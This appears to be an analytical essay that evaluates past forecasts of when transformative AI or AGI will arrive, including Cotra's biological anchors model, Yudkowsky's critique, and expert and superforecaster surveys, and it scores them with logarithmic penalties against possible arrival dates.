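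A written record helps against both habits. Readers can ask of any claim of vindication whether the forecaster dated the prediction in advance, gave it a probability and disagreed with rivals, and whether anyone knows the outcome yet.

### Yudkowsky's critique and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, wrote the critique as a series of imaginary conversations in which he gives each speaker much the same answer. One speaker is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that a brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and expected strong AI around 2010, when supercomputers would match it. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Another speaker estimates that all of evolution took about 10⁴³ operations. Open Philanthropy then appears with an estimate of the computation needed to train a brain-sized network.

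He argues that three quantities determine the date of AGI: the computing power available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. Biology can't supply the other two, he argues, because an AI will use computation as differently from a brain as it uses energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He concludes that the anchors provide almost no information about the date, and that calculating them in several ways doesn't help.

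He also expected the builders of AGI to use a different method from the one whose computing needs Cotra had estimated, because three decades is long enough for big shifts in a busy field. When he applied her rate of algorithmic progress to the past, it seemed to imply two things he did not find believable: that methods from before the transformer could match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about twice its computation, and that the methods of 2006 could play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computation used by the program AlphaGo.

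Lastly, he cited "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that every AI forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 draft had a median of about 2050.

*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021) answered that most of this targeted an assumption Cotra had not made. She had estimated when one expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable. AI would come sooner if someone found a cheaper route first, so her estimate could serve as a soft upper bound on the date. Karnofsky thought that something not far from the GPT design would probably work, given enough computation and decades of further invention, while Yudkowsky thought it probably would not. If Yudkowsky was right, the calculation gave no upper bound, because no amount of money would make that route succeed.

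On Platt's law, Karnofsky noted that his own median was forty years away and that several people who had used the report had medians of fifteen years or less. He also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020, saying it was impressively good for its time if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2040, as he took Yudkowsky to expect. This is generous, since if AGI arrives in 2030, the wait will have been 42 years and Moravec expected 22, but most people in 1988 would not have come that close.

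In the essay, the imaginary Open Philanthropy objects that Yudkowsky can't know the calculation errs on the late side if it has no bearing on the date. Yudkowsky grants that there is "some justice" in this. He then makes two separate claims, that the anchors are useless and that, on his own view of AI, Cotra's dates are too late.

### What has become of each part of the critique

Nobody has yet observed how much computation a transformative model needs, so the claim that the anchors are uninformative remains untested. It has gained some support from an objection by a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra had estimated that the technology of 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer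 twenty years earlier or later, when machine learning was in a very different state, so they are a poor measure of how good its algorithms were in 2020.

The researcher who defended Open Philanthropy in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* accepted that support for such comparisons was "very small and fragile" and proposed a way to test them. Someone could collect human inventions from 1950 and 2000 and check whether, at each date, they lagged behind nature by about the same factor in different fields. If they did, the gap in other fields would be some guide to the gap in AI. The researcher thought few people could do this work and most of them had better things to do.

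Whether a new paradigm has arrived depends on how big a change has to be to count as one. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander says none has arrived. Models began to reason at length before answering in 2024, and he treats this as a kink in the trend. A critic on LessWrong replied that this was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

The essay also makes a weaker claim that is easier to check. Yudkowsky wrote that even an improvement within deep learning would "obviate your calculations" if it halved costs in less than two years. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress is much faster than that. If that estimate is roughly right, he was correct that methods would improve faster than Cotra allowed for, even though deep learning is still the paradigm. He gave no rate of his own, so he gets credit for predicting the direction of the error but not its size.

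One of his more specific guesses was pessimistic about AI. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with 2021 techniques, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Developers have gone far past that level, but they changed the training as well as the scale, and nobody has trained a network as large as the one he described. A defender can therefore say that his conditions were never met, which is one of the excuses Tetlock described but is true in this case. A judge should leave the guess unscored, though it plainly gave no indication of how much people would get out of GPT-3's descendants.

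No outcome has yet shown whether Cotra's median is too late. Yudkowsky declined to name a year and said only that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050". He had earlier bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, though Alexander notes in *Biological Anchors* that he was not entirely serious. Faster progress than Cotra assumed favours an earlier median than hers, as she has said herself, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's was better. One participant in the 2025 discussion guessed that Cotra's original median for the event in the Caplan bet would have been about 2056. If so, an arrival after about 2043 would be closer to her date than to Yudkowsky's 2030 date.

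Yudkowsky later summed up his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". An early arrival would support only the claim he added when pressed to say whether Cotra's estimate was too early or too late. It would not vindicate the position in his summary, because saying that nobody can know the date is not the same as forecasting an early one.

### Open Philanthropy's record

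In December 2025, Yudkowsky charged that Open Philanthropy's view in 2020 centred on AGI about thirty years away, that this view was bad, and that it determined funding and public messages, displacing saner views. He extended the charges to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and especially to its members in Oxford. Open Philanthropy was the movement's largest funder.

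His critics mostly accepted his description. The researcher who thought the foundation looked great in retrospect agreed that a median of about thirty years was reasonable if one had to attribute a single belief to the foundation around 2020.

A commenter called titotal wrote that nobody can know yet whether the belief was bad, because the event hasn't happened. Matthew Barnett, who has also studied past AI forecasts, pointed out that Cotra's definition requires AI capable of raising world growth to 20–30% a year. He thought a median of about 2050 for that was still reasonable, and his own was around 2045. This is a sound defence of the forecast as Cotra worded it, but a weaker defence of the foundation if its staff, like many readers, treated her date as a date for AGI.

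Others defended the report by saying that parts of the movement had expected AI even later, and that Cotra's report pulled them towards earlier dates by giving only about a fifth of the probability to the years after 2100. One commenter compared Cotra's forecast of training costs with those of superforecasters. In 2022, superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Two years earlier, Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025. Grok 4 cost well under $1 billion to train, but more than the superforecasters expected for 2050.

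Defenders also cite the report's hedges. Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2036, and Karnofsky gave it more than 10%. Yudkowsky rejects this defense. He compares the foundation to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of it sinking within the week while someone else is shouting for people to get to the lifeboats. One reply was that this passenger was also among the main people acting on the possibility that the ship would sink soon.

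The hedge deserves some credit, which a scoring rule can measure. If one forecaster gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2036 and another gives it 10%, and it does arrive by then, the first will have given the outcome five times as much probability as the second, and 3.3 times as much as Cotra did. If it doesn't arrive by then, the second will have given the outcome 1.8 times as much probability as the first. So a 10% chance is a real forecast that would score badly but not disastrously if AI came early, though Yudkowsky is right that it doesn't count as a prediction of early AI.

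Cotra's quick revision also counts in the foundation's favour, at least as a sign that its staff were paying attention to the evidence. She published it three months before ChatGPT's release, so she changed her mind without having seen that product's success.

The charge about funding is separate, because a wrong forecast can have little effect on grants and a correct one can still lead to bad grants. Yudkowsky wanted evidence that, before ChatGPT, people who expected AI sooner had controlled substantial money or had the foundation's reputation behind them. He said that tolerance of dissent inside the foundation would not impress him. He recalled its staff telling him that it would decide whether to fund his own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based on the views represented in the reports by Cotra and Carlsmith.

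People who knew the foundation remembered things differently. One wrote that many of its staff had median forecasts of under thirty years, and that it aimed most of its AI safety spending at scenarios with earlier AI and higher risk, because those seemed easier to influence. The researcher with the funded centre had once asked someone at Open Philanthropy for an opinion but got none, because the foundation did not want grantees to adopt its beliefs. An engineer on Davidson's later model, which gave earlier dates than Cotra's, said that the basic version existed by December 2021, although the report came out after ChatGPT.

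A funder whose median forecast is late can still reasonably spend on early scenarios. Suppose a dollar does six times as much good if AI arrives by 2036 as it does if AI arrives later. With a 15% chance of early arrival, the early scenarios get a weight of 0.15 × 6 = 0.90 and the late ones get 0.85, so a careful funder would care slightly more about the early ones. The forecast still matters a lot, because at a 50% chance the early scenarios would outweigh the late ones by six to one.

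Yudkowsky's charge is stronger when applied to public messages. One participant remembered a private talk in 2018 at which advisers close to Open Philanthropy said they took short timelines seriously, but demanded confidentiality because openness might draw more people into building AI. If that is accurate, some people near the foundation held the views Yudkowsky wanted it to promote and chose not to publish them. That choice might have been wise, but it left Cotra's date as the one outsiders saw.

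Nearly all of this evidence on influence comes from people with a stake in the answer, recalling events three or more years later. A better test would sort the foundation's grants from before November 2022 by the AI arrival dates for which each would have been useful. This test wouldn't require knowing when AI will arrive.

### Eight dates from Oxford

Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, answered the charge about Oxford with data. In 2017 he asked well-known institute staff to draw their forecast distributions for AGI without seeing one another's. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord, whose own median was 2034, wrote under Yudkowsky's post that the forecasts "have held up well".

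The list is good evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that Oxford expected a thirty-year wait. Six of the eight medians were within 18 years, so the claim is wrong about these people, though it may be right about others. William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement who was also in Oxford, admitted in the same discussion that his views on timelines had been wrong at the time. The list also isn't evidence of what the group promoted, because Ord published it eight years later.

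Before 2034, the claim that the dates have held up can mean several things. It might mean that nothing has contradicted them. By the end of 2026 only the 2024 date has passed, and that forecaster gave a later arrival an even chance. But nothing has contradicted the 2079 date either, and nobody cites it as a success.

It might mean that they score well on the years without AGI. The full distributions would be needed to work this out, but a rough version is possible if each forecaster gave AGI the same chance every year. For a median n years after 2017, the probability of arrival by the end of 2026 is then

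1 − 2^(−9/n)

| Median date | Probability of AGI by the end of 2026 | Logarithmic penalty so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 59% | 0.89 |
| 2034 | 31% | 0.37 |
| 2079 | 10% | 0.10 |

On this measure the person who said 2079 is winning, as anyone with a late date would be.

Ord most likely means that 2034 still looks sensible to informed people. It does, and this is a little more impressive than it sounds. Under the same assumption, someone who said 2034 in 2017 and had since learned only that AGI had not come should now have a median of 2043. If 2034 still seems right, other evidence must have moved the estimate nine years earlier. But this compares an old forecast with newer ones, and all of them may be wrong. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody should be sure when AI will transform the world, because "there just isn't enough evidence to pin it down". By that standard, it is too early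 to say that 2034 was a good answer.

The group's date also depends on how one summarises the list. The median of the eight medians is 2034, and removing any one person doesn't change it, while their average is about 2041. If the arrival came in 2041, one could argue for using either figure.

There may also be a selection effect, since people are more likely to bring out an old forecast when it looks good, and nobody knows how many similar exercises from 2017 have not been made public. Even sympathetic people can misremember a forecast. MacAskill recalled Ord's median as 15 years, whereas Ord's records show 17. The difference is small and may just be rounding, but we know about it because Ord kept records.

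### "Twenty years too late"

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander judges Cotra more favourably than Yudkowsky does. He writes that her premises were "impressively correct" but her conclusion was twenty years too late. He says she was right that more computation would drive progress, and that people could measure better algorithms by how much computation they saved.

The premises can't all have been correct if the model's arithmetic was sound and its conclusion was false. Alexander blames most of the error on the rate of algorithmic progress, which was itself a premise. He means that the structure of the model was right. The record supports him on the parts that anyone can check, such as the size of the largest training run, but the biggest premise, the amount of computation required, remains unchecked. He concedes that the anchors may have come out well by luck.

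The twenty years are the gap between Cotra's median of 2052 and the dates around 2030 that many forecasters favoured when Barnett wrote, so they are not a measured error either. Her median will have been seven years too late if transformative AI arrives in 2045, the date Barnett expects, and eight years too early if it arrives in 2060.

Alexander also argues that the strangest anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest cancel out and leave the model close to its most plausible anchor. A critic answered with an invented economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of help from aliens. The two might cancel out, but a prime minister would stop trusting the other 80% of the forecast. The comparison is deliberately unfair to Cotra, as the critic acknowledges, but two bad estimates that offset each other don't make the middle one any better.

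Yudkowsky had anticipated a verdict like Alexander's. He wrote that somebody in 2040 would look back and claim that everything had happened on trend since 2020, but that no one could know in advance which trend that person would pick. This is a fair warning about hindsight, and it applies to some of the graphs that people now cite, such as METR's time horizons, which did not exist in 2020. It applies less to effective compute, because Cotra chose that measure in writing before the data came in, although she got its growth rate wrong.

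Alexander also credits Yudkowsky for arguing that either deep learning would succeed quickly, or it would take until the 2050s and somebody would find a better method before then. Both possibilities lead to a date earlier than Cotra's, and Alexander thinks the first has come true. But deep learning could also stall short of transformative AI while researchers take decades to find a replacement. Progress in 2026 has made this less likely, but it remains possible as long as models that can prove famous theorems do badly at open-ended work.

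### Kokotajlo's 2030

Kokotajlo reports that soon after Cotra's draft came out, he entered his own value for each parameter in her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. His main change was to lower her estimate of the computation required with 2020 algorithms, which he thought was much too high. To get the same median by changing only that estimate, he would have had to lower the middle of its distribution by about five orders of magnitude.

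Yudkowsky objected that a method adds nothing if it can produce 2030 as easily as 2050. He asked why forecasters don't admit that they start with an intuition and then look for parameters to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't think he had started with the intuition. He said that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though it was hard to be sure. He agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe, and that intuition is still central to his own forecasts.

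The dates fit his account. In Lifland's list, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2050 to 2030 by November 2020, two months after Cotra released her draft. But OpenAI had published GPT-3 in mid-2020, and it persuaded many people that AI was closer than they had thought. We can't tell from the list how much each of the two influenced him.

Yudkowsky's objection is right about the date. When two careful people use the same spreadsheet and get dates twenty years apart, the date comes from their inputs, and using the spreadsheet should not make either forecast more credible. Arrival in 2030 would therefore vindicate Kokotajlo's estimate of the requirement more than Cotra's method, and only if the other inputs had also been about right.

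His objection goes too far if it means that the model is useless. One participant compared the model to the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy. Early estimates ranged from a thousand to a hundred million, but the equation itself is not wrong, and people can use it to find which quantities they disagree about. Cotra's model likewise let Kokotajlo and Cotra see that they disagreed mainly about the requirement, which they could not have learned from the two dates alone.

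Kokotajlo once said that everyone's timelines should come from variations on Cotra's model, since someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can enter that as a higher requirement. But if every belief about AI fits into the model, no result can count against its structure, only against the numbers people put in.

### The predictions behind the claims

Few of the predictions in these arguments are clearly stated and have a known outcome. The table includes another from Yudkowsky, who gave AI a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano, a researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, gave it 8%. The table also includes a prediction from some AI safety researchers who, as MacAskill remembers it, argued in 2017 that AGI was about five years away.

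| Prediction | Date and probability | Rival view | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: better methods overtake Cotra's estimate | Neither | Cotra: computation required halves every 2 to 3.5 years | Probably right |
| Yudkowsky: Olympiad gold for AI | 16% by 2025 | Christiano: 8% | Happened |
| Yudkowsky: AI kills everyone | About 50% by 2030, half in jest | Caplan bet against it | Unknown |
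| Safety researchers in 2017: AGI | About 2022, probability unknown | Seven of Ord's eight: 2032 or later | Did not happen |
| Cotra: largest training run costs $1 billion | 2025, no probability | Superforecasters: $300 million in 2050 | About $490 million |
| Cotra: transformative AI | 50% by about 2050 | Kokotajlo: 50% by 2030 | Unknown |
| Ord: AGI | 50% by 2034 | Two colleagues: 2054 and 2079 | Unknown |

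The Olympiad is the clearest case because Yudkowsky and Christiano each gave a probability for the same event by the same date. Both thought it unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it twice the probability Christiano did, which is a modest point in his favour. Cotra forecast the cost of training much better than the superforecasters did. These results concern mathematics and training costs rather than when advanced AI will arrive, and every arrival forecast settled so far predicted too early a date.

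Both sides also use the excuses that Tetlock described. MacAskill calls the researchers of 2017 "broadly qualitatively correct" but too aggressive in their numbers, which amounts to saying that only the timing was off. Alexander says Cotra got nearly everything right except one parameter, which is a version of "almost right". He has a better case than most people who say this, because Cotra had written in 2020 that she had researched that parameter least. But a judge who excuses Cotra's late date because her reasoning was good should be as patient with forecasters who gave too early a date, such as 2022.

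Neither side should get credit for unrecorded opinions. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that he had disapproved of the title *AI 2027* because it would damage its authors' credibility when 2027 came. He had not told them because he didn't expect that to have any effect. Kokotajlo answered that they had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project, that the title wasn't his own first choice, and that they would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had complained.

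## Comparison with other forecasts and with possible arrival dates

A forecast can do badly against the outcome and still have been the best one available when it was published. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Karnofsky's 2021 figures will look poor because they gave that year a probability of less than 1%. But anyone making plans in 2021 had to rely on some forecast, so a fair judge would also compare how much probability the other forecasts available then gave to 2028.

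### What else people could have used

The main alternative was to ask AI researchers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

Karnofsky relied on a larger survey from 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reports responses from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Most forecast when unaided machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2061. A minority forecast when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast gave this a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance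 within 122 years, by 2138.

The survey's date for automating all occupations was 77 years later than its date for machines that beat people at every task. The gap should be small, since a machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job too. It was still about 70 years when AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, repeated it in 2023. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the date for automating all occupations had moved from 2164 to 2116 in a single year.

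Two other surveys gave dates close to the first one. *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2019) reports that experts in 2018 gave even odds on AI automating 90% of tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports that machine learning researchers surveyed in late 2019 gave a date of 2060 for machines that can do all or almost all human tasks. Some of the 2016 respondents were also surveyed again, and their date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change could be due to chance.

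The forecasting website Metaculus had a continuously updated forecast for a much easier event, a single program passing four tests, including a Turing test and a test of common-sense reading. The median forecast was 2032 in August 2020, 2047 in October 2021 and 2028 in October 2022.

Few of the reports' named critics gave a forecast that a judge could score. Yudkowsky would say only that his median was well before 2050. Kokotajlo gave a date, 2030, and his forecast was the clearest early rival to Cotra's.

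| Forecast | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | High-level machine intelligence | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every occupation automatable | 2138 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90% of tasks automatable | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 99% of tasks automatable | 2068 |
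| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Machines can do every or almost every task | 2060 |
| Metaculus, August 2020 | One program passes four tests | 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2020 | AGI | 2030 |
| Metaculus, October 2021 | One program passes four tests | 2047 |

Forecasts available in 2021 ranged from 2030 to 2138, so Cotra's median of about 2050 and Karnofsky's of 2060 were ordinary. Karnofsky wrote that his probabilities were not far from what AI researchers seemed to predict, but he also thought there were signs that the researchers weren't "thinking too hard about the matter".

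### The long-range forecasts of the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament closed its forecasts on 31 October 2022, two years after Cotra released her draft. Its participants had seen the progress made in the meantime and had read the reports, which some teams cited in their discussions, so their forecasts are not an independent comparison.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports answers to a version of the Metaculus question with four somewhat harder tests. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046, though only nine AI experts answered. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 13% chance that cheap AI able to fully replace human labour, or an equally large economic change, would arrive by 2070. They gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by the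 same date.

Some of these answers are inconsistent with each other. The same group gave 15% growth a 3% chance by 2100, lower than its figure for 2070. About 26% of the superforecasters put AGI by 2070 at even odds or better, yet about 38% agreed with the statement that it would arrive within 50 years. The tournament offered rewards for accuracy and required teams to write out their reasoning, but the later survey did neither.

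Hadshar also published the comparison with Cotra's model, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. She kept Cotra's estimates of the computation required and replaced three trends with ones she inferred from the superforecasters' answers.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
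| Computation required halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that the computation is affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| By 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| By 2100 | 78% | 60% |

(Cotra's 2.5 years for spending is an average over the century. Her trend starts with a doubling every two years.)

The median moves from about 2050 to about 2090, mostly because of slower growth in spending. The superforecasters were closer than Cotra on algorithms, the input she got most wrong. If Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold gain each year is right, the true halving time is about seven and a half months. But the superforecasters had forecast progress on one image-recognition benchmark, an easier target than Cotra's.

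Whether Cotra or the superforecasters better predicted computing prices depends on the date and measure used to check them. In 2022 Cotra raised her forecast for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The superforecasters forecast 7 × 10¹⁷ for 2024. Hadshar, using an Epoch AI estimate from 2023, concluded that Cotra's forecast would necessarily prove more accurate. But Grok 4's training run in 2025 got about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which is closer to the superforecasters' figure. However, the superforecasters' tournament asked about the retail price of a chip, while the Grok 4 figure reflects the cost of a whole training run.

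With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 35% chance that the computation is affordable by 2070, but the superforecasters themselves gave a 3.8% chance of transformative growth by then. The 2090 date is therefore not their own forecast. They evidently either rejected some other part of the model or thought that affordable computation would not soon lead to such growth.

### Penalties for four possible dates

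To score these forecasts against a date, a judge has to turn a few published probabilities into a probability for each year, most simply by spreading the probability evenly between the stated dates. Karnofsky's figures then give about 0.7% a year up to 2036 and 1.7% a year from 2036 to 2060. Cotra's 2022 figures were 10% by 2026, 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. They give 3.3% a year from 2030 to 2036.

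The table shows the logarithmic penalty for each of four arrival dates, with the yearly probability in brackets. A lower penalty is better. "By 2036" means by the end of that year. Kokotajlo published only a median, so his row assumes the same risk every year. Cotra's 2022 forecast has no figure after 2050, so her last entry assumes that the rate for the 2040s continues.

| Forecast | 2028 | 2032 | 2040 | 2055 |
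|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (2020), AGI | 3.2 (4.1%) | 3.5 (3.1%) | 4.0 (1.8%) | 5.1 (0.6%) |
| Cotra's model (2020), affordable compute | 4.8 (0.8%) | 4.1 (1.7%) | 3.9 (2.0%) | 5.1 (0.6%) |
| Karnofsky (2021), transformative AI | 5.0 (0.7%) | 5.0 (0.7%) | 4.1 (1.7%) | 4.1 (1.7%) |
| Davidson (2021), AGI | 5.3 (0.5%) | 5.3 (0.5%) | 6.2 (0.2%) | 6.2 (0.2%) |
| 2016 survey, every task | 4.6 (1.0%) | 4.6 (1.0%) | 4.4 (1.3%) | 4.4 (1.3%) |
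| 2016 survey, every occupation | 5.3 (0.5%) | 5.3 (0.5%) | 5.5 (0.4%) | 5.5 (0.4%) |
| Cotra (2022), transformative AI | 4.4 (1.3%) | 3.4 (3.3%) | 3.3 (3.8%) | 4.6 (1.0%) |
| Superforecasters (2022), four tests | 5.6 (0.4%) | 5.6 (0.4%) | 4.0 (1.8%) | 4.0 (1.8%) |
| Superforecasters (2022–23), AGI | 5.9 (0.3%) | 5.9 (0.3%) | 5.9 (0.3%) | 5.9 (0.3%) |

If AI arrives in 2028, Kokotajlo's forecast does best by a wide margin, because it gave that year about six times as much probability as Karnofsky's did. For arrival in 2032, Kokotajlo's forecast and Cotra's revised forecast are almost tied, and for 2040 Cotra's revised forecast does best. For 2055, the superforecasters' forecast for the four tests does best, with Karnofsky's a close second. Among the forecasts published by the end of 2021, Kokotajlo's is best for 2028 and 2032, Cotra's model for 2040, and Karnofsky's for 2055.

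Most of the gaps are small. A difference of 0.7 means one forecaster gave the outcome twice as much probability as the other, and a difference of 1.6 means five times as much. Someone who had trusted two forecasters equally would afterwards place 67% of their trust in the better-scoring one in the first case and 83% in the second.

Karnofsky's probabilities never differ much from those of the researchers who answered the question about tasks. They gave 1.5 times as much probability as he did to 2028 and 2032, and he gave 1.3 times as much as they did to 2040 and 2055. A reader in 2021 who ignored Open Philanthropy's work and copied the survey would have lost or gained very little. The reports may still have been worth writing for their reasoning, which people could criticize and correct.

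However, that reader would have had to pick the right survey question. The researchers who forecast the automation of every occupation do worse than the others on all four dates, by 0.7 to 1.2. That difference comes from a change in the question's wording, and it is as large as many of the gaps between rival forecasters.

Davidson's row can serve as a baseline because he deliberately ignored what AI systems can do. Karnofsky gave 2040 eight times as much probability as Davidson, but gave 2028 only 1.3 times as much. If AI arrives in 2028, the research on brains and computing trends will have made Karnofsky's forecast barely better than one that ignored both.

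### What the even spread hides

The even spread creates false jumps in the curves. Cotra's 2022 penalty is 3.3 if AI arrives in December 2040 and 4.6 if it arrives a month later, because her yearly rate drops from 3.8% to 1% at that point, though she clearly did not expect such a sudden change.

The table also penalizes her too heavily for an arrival in 2055. Her 2020 model has a median of 2052, so an arrival three years later should score well, but the table gives it 5.1, one of the worst penalties for that date. Spreading probability evenly between her published points, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, moves some of it from the 2050s to the end of the century. The model's curve was rising by roughly 2 percentage points a year around the median, which would give a penalty of about 4.

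The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the 2020s. Cotra's spreadsheet gives 5.2% by 2028 and 7.7% by 2030, so the curve was rising by about 1.2 percentage points a year rather than 0.8. Using the real curve would cut the model's penalty for 2028 from 4.8 to about 4.4, which is lower than the survey's.

Rounding also affects the penalties. Karnofsky wrote "more than 10%" for 2036. If he meant 15%, his penalty for 2028 falls from 5.0 to 4.6. If Cotra's 2022 forecast had said 5% by 2026 instead of 10%, as one reader suggested, her penalty for 2028 would fall from 4.4 to 3.7. Changes to the forecasts that no one would have argued about at the time can therefore move the penalties by nearly as much as most of the gaps in the table, so a difference of less than about 0.7 should be given little weight.

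The differences between the forecast events matter more than any of this. The table's comparison assumes that all of the events happen at the same time, but decades could separate them.

### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

The penalties would be easier to interpret if forecasts this far ahead had a known track record. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, looked for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead that someone had checked. He concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from those he found.

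Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. In 1964, experts predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Other forecasts were precise, but no one had kept the right data. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The study Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only those aged 15 and over.

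Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each, but badly overconfident if they were 90% sure. Muehlhauser could seldom tell how hard the questions had been, because nobody had recorded what a simple method, such as extending the trend, would have predicted at the time. Many forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies had ever checked their accuracy.

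The best data came from Tetlock's studies of political experts, who had answered questions about the next 1 to 25 years. His 2005 book could include only a few ten-year forecasts. People often cite it for the claim that expert accuracy declines toward chance after five years. Muehlhauser looked up the figures and found a smaller decline than he had expected.

Tetlock's later tournaments mostly used questions that resolved within six months. In those tournaments, superforecasters were about as good at picking the more likely outcome a year ahead as four months ahead, while ordinary forecasters did no better than chance a year ahead. Muehlhauser thought this was at least compatible with a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods, but results at one year may not hold at forty.

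Tetlock and colleagues reported on the 25-year forecasts, whose dates have now passed, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* quotes an average Brier score of 0.07 for experts at 25 years and calls it not terrible. This score also needs a baseline, because Tetlock had chosen things that seldom change, such as national borders and the list of nuclear powers. If 7.6% of the events happened, someone who said 7.6% every time would also have scored 0.07. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on borders.

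If the forecasters are right, transformative AI will bring rapid change. Expecting little change is a good habit on most political questions and would have worked well for decades on AI, but it would fail badly when transformative AI arrives, which is the event that matters here.

The dates of a few long-range AI forecasts have also passed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that Donald Michie polled people attending a London lecture series in 1972, and most of them thought human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. They were right, unlike Herbert Simon in 1965. But "at least 50 years" has no upper limit, and a single poll shows little about the respondents' forecasting skill.

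The 2016 survey also included 32 shorter-range milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded them in 2023 and warned that deciding when AI first did something is hard and subjective. The surveyed researchers had expected AI to group unfamiliar objects into classes by the middle of 2020, and it did so in 2021. They had also expected it to handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022, but Asterisk judged that this had not happened. These forecasts were for only a few years ahead, so their results are weak evidence about the same researchers' date of 2061.

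*Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five groups of forecasters, found that every group had moved its dates earlier in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable. There is no good reason to expect the forecasts of 2020 and 2021 to be more accurate than those groups' forecasts, though there is also no strong evidence that such forecasts must fail.

### What can be checked in 2030, 2036 and 2060

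The checks in 2030 will mostly concern inputs. The tournament has questions for that year on the price of computation, the cost of the largest training run and the efficiency of image recognition, all of which are relevant to Cotra's trends. Training Grok 4 in 2025 already cost more than the superforecasters expected any run to cost by 2030. Cotra's trend projects spending of about $5.7 billion by 2030, which no one can yet confirm or rule out.

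The end of 2030 is also Kokotajlo's original median. If AGI has not arrived by then, his penalty will be 0.69 and Karnofsky's 0.06, because Karnofsky gave that outcome nearly twice the probability. This would be the first real evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast from the passing of time, though not very strong evidence.

The best date for a direct comparison is 2036 because most of the forecasters published a probability for it, so a judge won't need the even spread. The last row comes from AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects forecasts from Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold. In June 2026, these forecasts put the chance of AGI at 55% before 2030 and 74% before 2036.

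| Forecast | Probability by 2036 | Penalty if the event has happened | Penalty if it has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2021) | 8% | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Karnofsky (2021) | More than 10% | At most 2.3 | At least 0.11 |
| Cotra's model (2020) | 18% | 1.7 | 0.20 |
| 2016 survey, every task | 20% | 1.6 | 0.22 |
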